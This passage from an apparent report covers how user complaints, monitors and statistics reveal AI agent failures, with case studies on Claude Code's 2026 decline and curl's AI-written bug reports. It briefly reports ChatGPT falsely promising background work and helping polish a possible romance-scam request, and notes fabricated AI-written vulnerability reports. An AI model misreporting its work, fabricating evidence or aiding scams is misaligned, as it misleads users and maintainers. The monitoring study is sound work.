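People who don't know that an AI agent was involved are the least represented. An applicant whose scanned CV was discarded by a recruiter's agent will almost never report an agent failure, and neither will a supplier who assumes that a member of staff sent a mistaken order. They may still complain about the result. The supplier will ring the company, but the complaint will go to the purchasing department as a human error unless somebody checks who placed the order.

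Publicity changes who reports and how often. People learn from a news story that the fault exists, that it wasn't their own mistake and that the company is listening, which removes several of the reasons for not reporting in the table of doctors' excuses. If the reporting rate rises from 4% to 12%, the two reports a day become six even though the agent hasn't changed. Some of the new reports will also differ in kind. During the GPT-4o episode, according to Dai and colleagues, people posted responses they had deliberately provoked alongside problems they had met in ordinary use. Provoked responses can be evidence of what a model is capable of, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Dai and colleagues also warn of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a system with hostile reports.

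### Comparing products by their complaints

Suppose two agents each handle 100,000 tasks a day. Agent A has an obvious "report a problem" button and technically skilled users, while Agent B has neither.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 200 | 600 |
| Noticed (25%) | 50 | 150 |
| Reporting rate | 12% | 2% |
| Reports a day | 6 | 3 |

Agent B fails three times as often as Agent A but gets half as many complaints. Dividing complaints by the number of tasks does not help, because both agents did the same number. A buyer who compared them by complaints would choose the less reliable agent, and a company that removed the reporting button from Agent A would appear to have improved it. Comparing two versions of one agent is safer if its users, reporting form and publicity stay the same.

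Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate the reporting rate from the reports themselves, using duplicates. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down. Any further reports before the city inspects it show how readily people there report fallen trees. If reports of a given type of problem arrive at random at a steady rate λ, the estimate is

λ = further reports ÷ total time from each first report to the end of counting

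The count has to exclude the first report, because a tree enters the data only when someone reports it. The end of the counting period also must not depend on the next report, because if the city stopped counting just before each second report, it would always count zero.

Suppose the shop knows of ten separate faults in its agent. Each stayed unfixed for six days after the first complaint, and together they drew 30 further complaints over those 60 fault-days, so λ is 0.5 complaints per fault per day. If similar faults in another company's agent draw 0.1 a day from a similar number of customers, that company's complaint total may be low because its customers report faults less often, rather than because its agent is better.

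The method works for a fault that persists and affects many people, such as mishandled vouchers. It cannot help with a one-off failure, which produces no duplicate complaints. It also depends on recognising when two complaints concern the same fault, and it assumes a steady rate of complaints, which a burst of publicity would disrupt.

### Estimating the failures that nobody reported

A company with two channels for complaints can estimate how many failures occurred, including unreported ones, by using capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

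Suppose that in one month the shop's support tickets reveal 60 distinct failures, counting repeated complaints about the same one only once. Public posts reveal 40, and 12 appear in both. The tickets therefore include 12 of the 40 failures found in the posts, or 30%. If tickets catch 30% of all failures, and they caught 60, the total is

N = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The shop has seen 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 of them, which leaves about 112 missing from both channels. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the method to count infections, gives an adjusted formula that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 61 × 41 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 191. Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 120 to 265.

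The formula rests on four assumptions, all of which are hard to meet for an agent. The set of failures must stay the same during the month, but it changes if the operator edits the prompt halfway through. The shop must be able to match a ticket with a post about the same failure, even when the post is anonymous and vague. If it missed four of the twelve matches, the estimate from the simple formula would rise from 200 to 300. The two channels must be independent, and every failure must be equally likely to turn up in a given channel. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for security flaws found by feeding programs random inputs, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and the discoveries are not independent.

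Dependence between the channels biases the estimate in a predictable direction. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence gives too low a total and negative dependence gives too high a one. The shop's own figures fit several different totals:

| How the channels are related | Overlap expected if independent | Actual overlap | True total |
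|---|---|---|---|
| The same annoyed experts file tickets and post | 8 | 12 | 300 |
| Independent | 12 | 12 | 200 |
| People who get help through a ticket don't bother to post | 20 | 12 | 120 |

The shop sees 60, 40 and 12 in each row, so it calculates 200 each time. It could learn something about how forum posts and tickets are related by asking people how they came to post. If support staff send customers to the public forum, or the forum's moderators tell people to open a ticket, this inflates the overlap and the true total is higher than 200.

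Even without such referrals, the two channels may tend to miss the same failures, as evaluations and complaints do. Capture–recapture covers only the failures that somebody could have reported. If the agent also produced 500 summaries that month with errors that no customer could recognise, none would appear in either list, and the estimate would still be 200.

Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested how much the bias matters by simulating populations of 5,000 patients and three surveillance systems that each detected some of them. They added referrals between the systems, a higher chance of detection for older patients, and differences between places. Each of the five methods they tried was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that let a patient's chance of detection depend on earlier detections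 came within 20% to 30% of the true total. An error of 30% would be a great improvement on what a company usually knows about its unreported failures, although other reviewers had called capture-recapture an "act of faith".

Braeye and colleagues had three sources, and a company should try to have three as well, because it can't tell from two lists alone whether one depends on the other. A random audit can serve as the third list. If the audit finds 50 failures and only 5 of them are in the tickets, then users probably report about 10% of failures through tickets, not the 30% estimated from the overlap with public posts.

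### Frustration, retries and abandonment

A dissatisfied user who doesn't report a failure may still repeat or reword the question, swear or leave. These signs of failure are far more common than ratings, but harder to interpret.

Hong and colleagues derived rules for spotting failures from what users did just before and after clicking "dislike". One rule counts a reply as skimmed if the user sends the next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. Nam and colleagues used the tone of the developer's next message. Their automated classifier agreed with human readers on 85% of the messages checked in the negative class, although it had initially tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger. Developers whose tone was more negative in one month were slightly less likely to return the next (correlation 0.15).

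OpenAI uses signals like these to find problems that its tests did not anticipate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models scan ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood is worsening. The models then check whether ChatGPT caused the change and group the cases by theme. One user had asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either cells or whole rows. The macro deleted whole rows, and OpenAI would have struggled to identify the failure without the user's dismayed reply. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do.

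Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They are therefore a better place to look for violations than a random sample, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If the mood worsened in 10% of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, searching only the conversations that worsened would cover 20 violations and leave out 90. Sheahan's models found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations flagged for another reason. In one case, ChatGPT helped to polish a request for a gift card that may have been part of a romance scam. The models flagged it because the messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

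AI models would find it harder to identify bad replies without seeing how users reacted. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether a user had been satisfied, showing them the conversation only up to the assistant's reply. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good replies but only 62% of the bad ones, and all 26 overestimated how often users were satisfied. The models were worse at spotting long-winded or insensitive replies than factually wrong ones. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at detecting misbehaviour and judging how serious it was, so using models to review conversations should become more reliable as they improve.

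Abandonment is the hardest signal to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. Missing data on abandoned sessions can also distort an internal metric. The sessions Baumann and colleagues collected had an average success score of 73 out of 100. They calculated that the true average would be 59 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero.

All these signals come from the conversation, so they miss failures users discover later, such as the shop's missing refunds. Like thumbs ratings, they would also lose much of their independence if the company used them in training. Sheahan writes that OpenAI uses sentiment to choose which conversations to examine and does not treat it as a goal for the model.

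## Telling a new failure from ordinary complaints

At the reporting rates in the earlier example, an agent that spoils 200 tasks a day draws about two complaints a day. If the shop's support desk already gets 40 complaints a day about late parcels, lost passwords and slow banks, the total rises to about 42. The fourth premise is that somebody can detect that increase.

### Two extra complaints a day

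The number of complaints varies from day to day even when nothing has changed. If customers complain independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. With an average of 40 complaints a day, the standard deviation is about 6.3, so a day with 34 or 46 complaints would be unremarkable.

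Counting for longer helps, because the extra complaints add up faster than the random variation does. Over n days the shop expects 40n ordinary complaints, with a standard deviation of √(40n), and the fault adds 2n more. A common standard for an alarm is a rise of three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 740 attempts. The shop therefore needs

2n ≥ 3√(40n)

Squaring both sides gives 4n² ≥ 360n, so n is at least 90. In 90 ordinary days the shop would expect 3,600 complaints, with a standard deviation of 60, and with the fault it would expect 3,780. By then the agent would have spoiled 18,000 tasks.

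Even 90 days is optimistic, because the expected count only just reaches the threshold by then, which gives the shop about an even chance of crossing it. Reaching a 90% chance would take about six months.

For a baseline of B complaints a day and r extra ones, the same algebra gives n = 9B/r². Halving the baseline halves the wait, and doubling the extra complaints cuts it to a quarter. A company ten times the size would have 400 ordinary complaints and 20 extra ones a day, and would wait nine days instead of 90. But its agent would spoil 2,000 tasks a day, so the total before the alarm would be the same 18,000.

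The calculation also assumes that the shop knows its baseline and that the baseline stays constant. If the number of customers grows by 5%, complaints rise from 40 to 42 without any fault. Dividing complaints by tasks corrects for growth but not for seasonal changes such as Christmas. Complaints also often come in clusters, as when one lorry breaks down and thirty customers write about their parcels. If clustering makes the variance four times the average, the standard deviation doubles and the wait goes from 90 days to 360. Finally, the calculation assumes that the shop starts counting on the day the fault appears, but the shop has no way of knowing which day that is.

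### Sorting the complaints first

Suppose the shop labels each complaint by subject, and one complaint a day is normally about a refund that the agent promised and the customer never received. The fault raises that to three a day. The formula gives 9 × 1 ÷ 4, or 2.25 days, but it relies on the bell curve, which fits small counts badly. With exact Poisson probabilities and the same one-in-740 standard, the shop needs four days. It would normally expect four such complaints in that time, but with the fault it gets about twelve.

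| | All complaints | Missing refunds only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaints a day | 40 | 1 |
| Complaints a day with the fault | 42 | 3 |
| Days for an even chance of an alarm | 90 | 4 |
| Tasks spoiled by then | 18,000 | 800 |
| Days for a 90% chance of an alarm | About 186 | About 9 |

Sorting removes 39 irrelevant complaints a day and keeps the two relevant ones, if the sorter can recognise them. Customers' descriptions are harder to group than the crash reports in Microsoft's buckets. If half of the new complaints are misfiled under "slow bank", only one extra complaint a day remains in the right group, and the wait rises from four days to about 13.

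More groups also mean more false alarms. If the shop has 40 groups with one complaint a day in each, and tests every group every four days, it runs 3,650 tests a year. About three of them will raise an alarm by chance, which is a manageable number. A company that also splits each group by country, customer type and version will get far more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate them all.

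### Cumulative-sum charts

A shop that checks its counts every four days may be slow to notice a fault that starts halfway through a period. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence over from one day to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The shop picks an allowance k, somewhere between the normal rate and the rate it wants to catch, and updates a score every day:

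score today = max(0, score yesterday + complaints today − k)

The shop investigates when the score reaches a threshold h. If the normal rate is one complaint a day and the faulty rate is three, k, the number subtracted from each day's complaints, can be 2. In ordinary times the score tends to fall by one a day, but it cannot go below zero, so a quiet spring doesn't hide a fault that begins in summer. After a fault begins, the score rises by one a day on average. If the first four days bring 3, 2, 5 and 3 complaints, a score starting at zero goes to 1, 1, 4 and 5. With h set to 5, the shop investigates on the fourth day.

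The choice of threshold is a trade between false alarms and delay. Under the same Poisson assumptions, with the score at zero when the fault begins, it looks like this:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms, one group | Time between false alarms, 40 groups | Average delay | Tasks spoiled by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 4 days | 3.4 days | About 700 |
| 5 | 5 years | 7 weeks | 5.4 days | About 1,100 |
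| 7 | 64 years | 19 months | 7.4 days | About 1,500 |

Raising the threshold by two adds two days of delay and makes false alarms about twelve times rarer. The best row depends on how the shop responds to an alarm. If someone only has to spend an hour reading tickets, one false alarm every seven weeks is acceptable. If the shop has to switch off the agent, it may prefer the last row. If the agent could delete a customer's database, none of the rows is suitable, and the shop should investigate the first report.

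Charting complaints doesn't replace sorting them. If the shop charted all its complaints together and accepted one false alarm every five years, it would still need about ten weeks on average to notice the change from 40 to 42.

### Comparing one version with the others

Drug regulators have an extra handicap. They receive reports of side effects, but often do not know how many people took the drug, so they can't calculate a rate. Disproportionality analysis gets round this by comparing the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all the others. An operator can do the same with versions of an agent. Suppose the shop gives version 7 to some of its customers, and its 1,200 complaints in a month divide like this:

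| | Missing refund | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| All other versions | 27 | 1,053 | 1,080 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of version 7's complaints that concern missing refunds, divided by the same share for the other versions:

PRR = (12 ÷ 120) ÷ (27 ÷ 1,080) = 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4

A common rule in drug safety is to investigate a combination if it has a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which guards against flukes. Here chi-squared is about 19, so version 7 easily qualifies for investigation.

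The ratio is useful when an operator doesn't know the reporting rate. If version 7's customers complain twice as readily about everything, both of its cells double and the ratio stays at 4. For the same reason, the ratio can't be used to detect a general decline, since a version that triples every kind of complaint has a ratio of 1 for each. A second fault can also mask the first, because 108 new complaints about crashes would cut the ratio for refunds from 4 to about 2. A news story about missing refunds at version 7's customers would raise the ratio, because it would inflate only version 7's count of refund complaints.

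An operator has a record of how many tasks each version handled, a kind of count that drug regulators often lack. It can therefore also calculate complaints per task, which would reveal a general decline in performance. If it assigns customers to versions at random, differences in how readily customers complain mostly cancel out.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic has far more users than the shop, but it still needed weeks to tell a real decline from ordinary complaints. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

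| Change | In effect | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, and usage limits that ran out early |
| A prompt limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final reply | 16 April to 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

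Anthropic lowered the default effort because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss in intelligence. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

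The deletion bug came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. The software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the software displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

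Anthropic called a session left idle for an hour a corner case, but it was normal for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones. The tests presumably started with new sessions. If so, this is the old problem of tests that don't match the operational profile, which is how people use the software in practice.

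Anthropic tested the prompt change internally for several weeks, and none of its evaluations showed a decline. During the investigation, it removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops this small are hard to measure. If an agent passes 70% of its test tasks and each version gets its own random sample, an evaluation needs about 1,900 tasks per version for a three-point drop to equal two standard deviations.

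Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Even a serious fault can be hard to see in total complaints if it affects only a small share of sessions. If a bug triples the complaints from a tenth of all sessions, the total rises by only 20%. Claude was also gaining users quickly that spring, which increases complaints even when nothing is wrong.

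Sorting complaints by subject would probably not have isolated the deletion bug, because people complain all the time that agents forget things. Sorting by whether the session had been idle would have worked much better, but nobody had a reason to do that before they understood the bug. This limits how far the shop's four-day calculation applies to faults nobody has imagined.

### The session logs and the argument over them

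The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. In early April, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summarises her finding that, between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before a change to editing almost immediately, and that it made more mistakes and needed more correction.

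Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered on GitHub and in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He thought the thinking that the analysis counted as missing was probably just hidden, because a February update had stopped displaying it. He also pointed to the new effort setting and explained how to change it. Another participant suspected that a team running more than 50 agents at once had produced code too tangled for any agent to maintain. Several programmers who broke their work into small steps had noticed nothing wrong.

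Users need earlier records to compare an agent's behavior before and after a suspected decline. A participant who identified as the report's author wrote that Claude Code keeps its logs for only 20 days by default, so most users had only their memories for comparison. The same participant blamed a secret limit on the model's thinking for subscribers, which Anthropic denies. The report was right that Claude Code had got worse, and InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched the three changes Anthropic identified as causes. However, Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in the report, and part of the decline that Laurenzo measured began in February, before the first of those changes.

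Another explanation was circulating a week before Anthropic published its findings. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), people get used to a tool that once felt magical, expect more of it and start to notice its flaws. One participant in the Hacker News thread found 2.1 times as many expletives per message in a week of messages to Claude as in the three weeks before. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," the participant wrote. A rise in complaints could likewise come from a worse model or from less patient users.

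Independent benchmarks didn't resolve it. One participant pointed out that a public tracker of Claude Code's performance showed no problem. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker runs programming tasks every day and has no connection with Anthropic. It could detect a decline, since earlier in the year qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* had reported a statistically significant fall of about 4% over a month. But a daily benchmark is unlikely to leave its sessions idle for an hour, so it would probably have missed the deletion bug.

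Other outside measurements gave conflicting evidence of a decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode's result is therefore poor evidence of a sudden decline.

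Anthropic says that people who used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online helped it find and fix the faults. Such reports are a second way to satisfy the fourth premise, and they don't need to be compared with a baseline. If an engineer can follow a user's steps and watch the agent fail, it doesn't matter how many other people complained that day. A conversation sent through /feedback could also show that a session had resumed after a break, even if the user didn't mention it.

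Many users were unhappy with how long this took. Nolan writes that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said the company had "gaslit" them, and Dave Kennedy, the chief executive of TrustedSec, called a month's wait for the explanation "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and reset every subscriber's usage limits. In the first weeks, a real decline and a false alarm look much the same from the outside, so some of the delay was probably unavoidable. But inconclusive complaints don't justify telling users that the product is fine.

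Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. Gradual release also makes complaints easier to interpret, because the company can compare users who have the new version with users who still have the old one, as in the table for version 7. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the new version.

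### The infrastructure bugs of August 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier, in August and early September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run its models intermittently lowered the quality of the models' answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

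According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users were affected at least once. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the bug from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August.

Some users reported worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not easily tell those reports from normal variation, and began to investigate in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Under the formula for the wait, a fault that affects 20 times as many requests would, other things being equal, draw 20 times as many extra complaints and stand out in 1/400 of the time. A rise that would take 90 days to stand out at 0.8% of requests would take about five hours at 16%.

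In both episodes, three overlapping faults produced different symptoms for different people. The longest fault in each lasted about a month, and Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the causes. The 2025 bugs were in the computing infrastructure and the 2026 bugs were in the product built on top of it, so fixing the first set did nothing to prevent the second.

In both cases, the evaluations gave accurate results for the conditions they covered, but the worst faults lay outside those conditions. No engineer or model altered a test, a log or a grade. Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately cut quality to save computing power, which the company has repeatedly denied. Even if they were right, secretly using less computing power per answer would not be tampering with an evaluation. The episodes are therefore good evidence that complaints can reveal faults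 that untampered tests miss, but almost no evidence about whether complaints would expose a metric that somebody had gamed, altered or misreported.

### Reports written by machines

A baseline of 40 complaints a day depends on each complaint taking a person some effort to write, and AI models have removed most of that effort. The clearest record of the effect comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on many billions of devices. Its maintainers receive reports of security flaws, which are more technical than refund complaints, but the maintainers also have to decide which ones are real.

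From April 2019 curl paid rewards for valid reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such schemes. Then it received a large number of false reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one of them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash had not happened, and somebody or something had made up the debugging session that supposedly recorded it. Unlike vague complaints, which are easy to recognize, these reports were polite, confident and detailed, so a maintainer had to check the details to find that they were invented.

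Simple deterrents did little. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026. According to CoClaw, the project also moved its reports away from HackerOne, decided that this had been a mistake, and returned on 1 March without offering rewards.

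The false reports then largely disappeared, and a large number of accurate ones replaced them. By October 2026, Stenberg was objecting to the word "slop" because the reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy" (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*). Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money. But the models also improved greatly over the same months, and curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

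Accurate reports took more work than false ones. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) describes about ten new reports a day in late October, with thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities so far. He says in his slides that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time. Many of the reports describe real bugs that don't affect security. Others are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

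From 26 October, the curl project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. Over 90% of the reports in recent years had quickly turned out to be below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The volume of reports is unlikely to fall soon. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity.

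The shop will have the same trouble if customers' AI assistants start writing complaints for them. If the assistants raise the baseline from 40 complaints a day to 400, all accurate but most of them trivial, the wait for two extra complaints a day to stand out goes from 90 days to 900. Assistants might also report more of the serious faults. If the baseline and the extra complaints both rose tenfold, the wait would fall from 90 days to nine, because it shrinks with the square of the extra complaints. But if thousands of copies of one assistant noticed the same thing on the same morning, the counts would no longer follow a Poisson distribution, and fifty reports might describe fifty failures or the same failure fifty times.

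Reproducible evidence is more reliable than counts when complaints may be machine-written. Many of the scanning service's reports came with a small program that triggers the flaw, which a maintainer can run without relying on the written description. The shop could similarly ask for an order number and automatically check it against the bank's records, whether a person or a machine wrote the complaint. Rejecting machine-written reports outright would be a mistake, because it would exclude evidence like Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code, which was the most detailed public evidence in that case and carried a note that Claude had written it.

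## How quickly field signals arrive

The fifth premise is that the evidence arrives in time to limit the damage. That depends on the whole detection delay, from a fault's first effect until the responsible organisation recognises it. By sorting its complaints, the shop can recognise a fault about four days after the extra complaints begin, but they begin late because a reasonable customer waits ten days for a refund before complaining.

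### Six stages of delay

The delay has six stages. The times below are illustrative figures for the shop.

| Stage | What happens at the shop | Time | What automation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to harm | A payment request times out and the customer goes without £40 | Seconds | Nothing useful |
| Harm to notice | The customer looks for the money on a bank statement | 10 days | Check the bank's records instead of waiting for the customer |
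| Notice to report | The customer finds time to write | 1 day | Offer a shorter form |
| Report to triage | Staff read the complaint and file it under missing refunds | 1 day | Do it in seconds |
| Triage to recognised pattern | Enough similar complaints arrive | 4 days | Group them better, but not make them arrive sooner |
| Pattern to cause | An engineer finds the timeout | 2 days | Search the logs for what the cases have in common |

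The total delay is 18 days. It would still be 16 days if software filed every complaint instantly and halved the engineer's search time, because most of the delay comes before the shop receives a complaint.

Software that compares the agent's messages with the bank's records would avoid most of the wait for user reports, as crash telemetry does for crashes, but both detect only the kinds of failure they are designed to detect.

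A long first stage can be an advantage. If a coding agent leaves a database without indexes, nobody suffers until the tables grow large enough to slow searches. An engineer may read the code and fix it before then. Field reports can't help during those months, when the repair would be easiest, because users don't yet have a problem to report.

### Monitors and customers at Microsoft

Cloud companies record how each incident came to light, so customer reports can be compared with automatic monitors. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied 2022 incidents at 306 Microsoft services. Monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents. On average, excluding the most extreme 10% of cases, incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and incidents that engineers reported took about ten times as long. About a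 tenth of the customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times as long as the monitors' average.

Microsoft's researchers published ratios rather than actual times. If monitors took five minutes on average to detect an incident, customers would take about 53 minutes, and the slowest tenth of their cases would take nearly four hours or more. Engineers also needed about 3.75 times as long to mitigate incidents that customers reported as those that monitors detected. Ganatra and colleagues note that reports from people may lack the logs and other details that engineers need.

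The comparison is somewhat unfair to customers, who tend to report what the monitors have missed. Those incidents are probably harder to detect, and without the customers' slow reports, they might not be reported at all.

A slow report can also make the next detection faster. Ganatra and colleagues examined 579 repairs that followed severe incidents, and about 40% of them addressed the lack of a monitor for the fault. Once engineers add one, the same fault should set off an alarm in minutes. But monitors don't guarantee a quick response. In many outages, a monitor had already raised a less serious alert, but the on-call engineer had no guide explaining it and did not act.

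Microsoft's monitors detected a smaller share of incidents in generative AI services than in other services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in a sample from other services.

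| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in relative units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

For generative AI services, reports from people were less likely to be false alarms than reports from monitors, partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Those monitors have probably improved since 2024.

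Other failures are harder to monitor no matter how old the service is. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the service returned a bad answer without raising an error, which they call invalid inference. Users often found these failures.

Users can also report outages on public websites, where anyone can read the reports as they arrive. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) gathered 221,711 such reports about Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds over about three years and grouped them into 808 events. But *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found little overlap between the failures that users report and the ones that companies announce. In one comparison, users had reported only two of the four major problems that Amazon acknowledged.

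### Mining complaints in real time

Large consumer services receive too many messages for people to read, so some use software to look for new faults as the messages arrive. Tencent's iFeedback, an early system of this kind, tracks how often certain combinations of words appear, such as "save" with "video". It looks for periods with abnormal counts and groups the messages from those periods by problem. About 76% of the issues it flagged were real, according to *Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data* (Chen and Pei, 2024).

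Another tool, DIVER, raises alerts within seconds. *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback* reports that DIVER found 18 emerging issues in a month in the phone apps of WeChat, Tencent's messaging service.

Chen and Pei describe a third system, SkyNet, from the Chinese company ByteDance. It uses a language model to label each message by the type of bad experience it describes, so that "can't save my video" and "export fails" are grouped together. It predicts how many messages of each type to expect and raises an alarm when more arrive. It also watches social media and looks for clusters of similar complaints that fit no existing label. On ten months of past data from three services, it flagged 2,790 issues, or about nine a day. Developers confirmed 93% of them as real problems that deserved attention, which leaves a false alarm roughly every day and a half. It also found 58 of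 the 62 severe issues recorded in that period. Because the test used past data, it could not lead to earlier repairs.

Automated complaint monitoring cuts triage time to almost nothing and shortens the search for a pattern. Its speed matters most for failures that thousands of people notice at once, such as a video that won't save. An alert raised seconds after a complaint arrives saves little time if the customer waited ten days to send it.

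Even at WeChat's scale, some serious faults produce few complaints. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, studied a year of feedback on six WeChat services, just over 50 million messages. Between 11% and 67% of the messages reported a fault, depending on the service. The rest included questions, suggestions and personal troubles, such as wanting to change a user ID that contained an ex-girlfriend's name.

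Jiang and colleagues also graded 509 confirmed faults from 1, the most severe, to 5. More severe faults generally drew more messages, but one grade-2 fault drew only 15, while a grade-5 fault drew about 10,500. Each service received more than 20,000 messages a day on average, so 15 would be very hard to spot by counting. Angry wording and long messages were not reliable signs of a severe fault. A user's history helped a little. Of 80 people who had apparently reported a severe fault and had also sent other feedback that year, nine had reported other severe faults.

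### General Motors' ignition switch

Car owners reported a deadly fault in some General Motors cars within about a year, but the company did not recall them for another decade. The ignition switch turned too easily, so a knee brushing the key ring could shut off the engine. That also disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

The switch went into production in 2002. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint partly under headlight switches, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

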